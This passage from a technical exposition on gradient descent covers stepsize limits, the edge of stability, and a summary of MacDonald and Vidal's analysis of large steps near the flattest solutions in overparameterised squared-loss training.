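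In the worst case, a smaller tolerance also lowers the allowed stepsize, because it enlarges the region where β must bound the curvature. The width-free estimate avoids this by assuming a tolerance of at least order 1/√(rD). The theorem also requires η to stay below 2/β, so the loss falls at every step and the theorem does not apply to training at the edge of stability.

### Large steps near the flattest solutions

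MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size*, analyse step sizes beyond the stability limit, but only close to a solution. They study squared loss with more weights than values to fit. If the kernel matrix has no zero eigenvalue at the solutions, the weights that fit the data perfectly form a smooth surface. The sharpness at each point on this surface equals the kernel's largest eigenvalue there, and it varies across the surface. They analyse gradient descent near the flattest part.

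In suitable coordinates, let p be the position along the surface and z the displacement away from it along the top eigenvector. One step of gradient descent is then approximately

z′ = (1 − ηλ(p)) z + z³

p′ = p − ζz² ∇λ(p)

where λ(p) is the sharpness and ζ is positive. The first equation is the fixed-kernel rule with an extra cubic term. Near the stability limit 1 − ηλ is about −1, so the cubic term works against the oscillation and keeps it from growing without bound. The second equation moves the weights towards flatter solutions, at a speed proportional to the square of the oscillation. Errors in all other directions simply shrink.

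The outcome depends on how η compares with 2/λ*, where λ* is the sharpness of the flattest solutions:

- If η is below 2/λ*, training may start where the surface is too sharp for the stepsize. The oscillation then carries it to flatter solutions until it is stable, and it converges exponentially, usually a little short of the flattest point, as in the earlier catapult with two weights.
- If η equals 2/λ*, training does reach the flattest solutions, but the distance falls only like 1/√t.
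- If η is slightly above 2/λ*, no solution is stable. Training ends up jumping between two points on either side of the surface, at a distance of about √(ηλ* − 2) in these coordinates. For a stepsize 1% above the limit, that is 0.14.

MacDonald and Vidal verify their assumptions for matrix factorisation, which amounts to training a deep linear network, but not for networks with non-linear activations. Their simulations of a product of three 2 × 2 matrices match all three predictions. They say that their results do not explain progressive sharpening and apply only to the very end of the edge of stability. A kernel proof follows training from random weights to zero loss, whereas their theorems assume that training has already come close to a flat solution. Even then, the loss never reaches zero when the stepsize is just above the limit.
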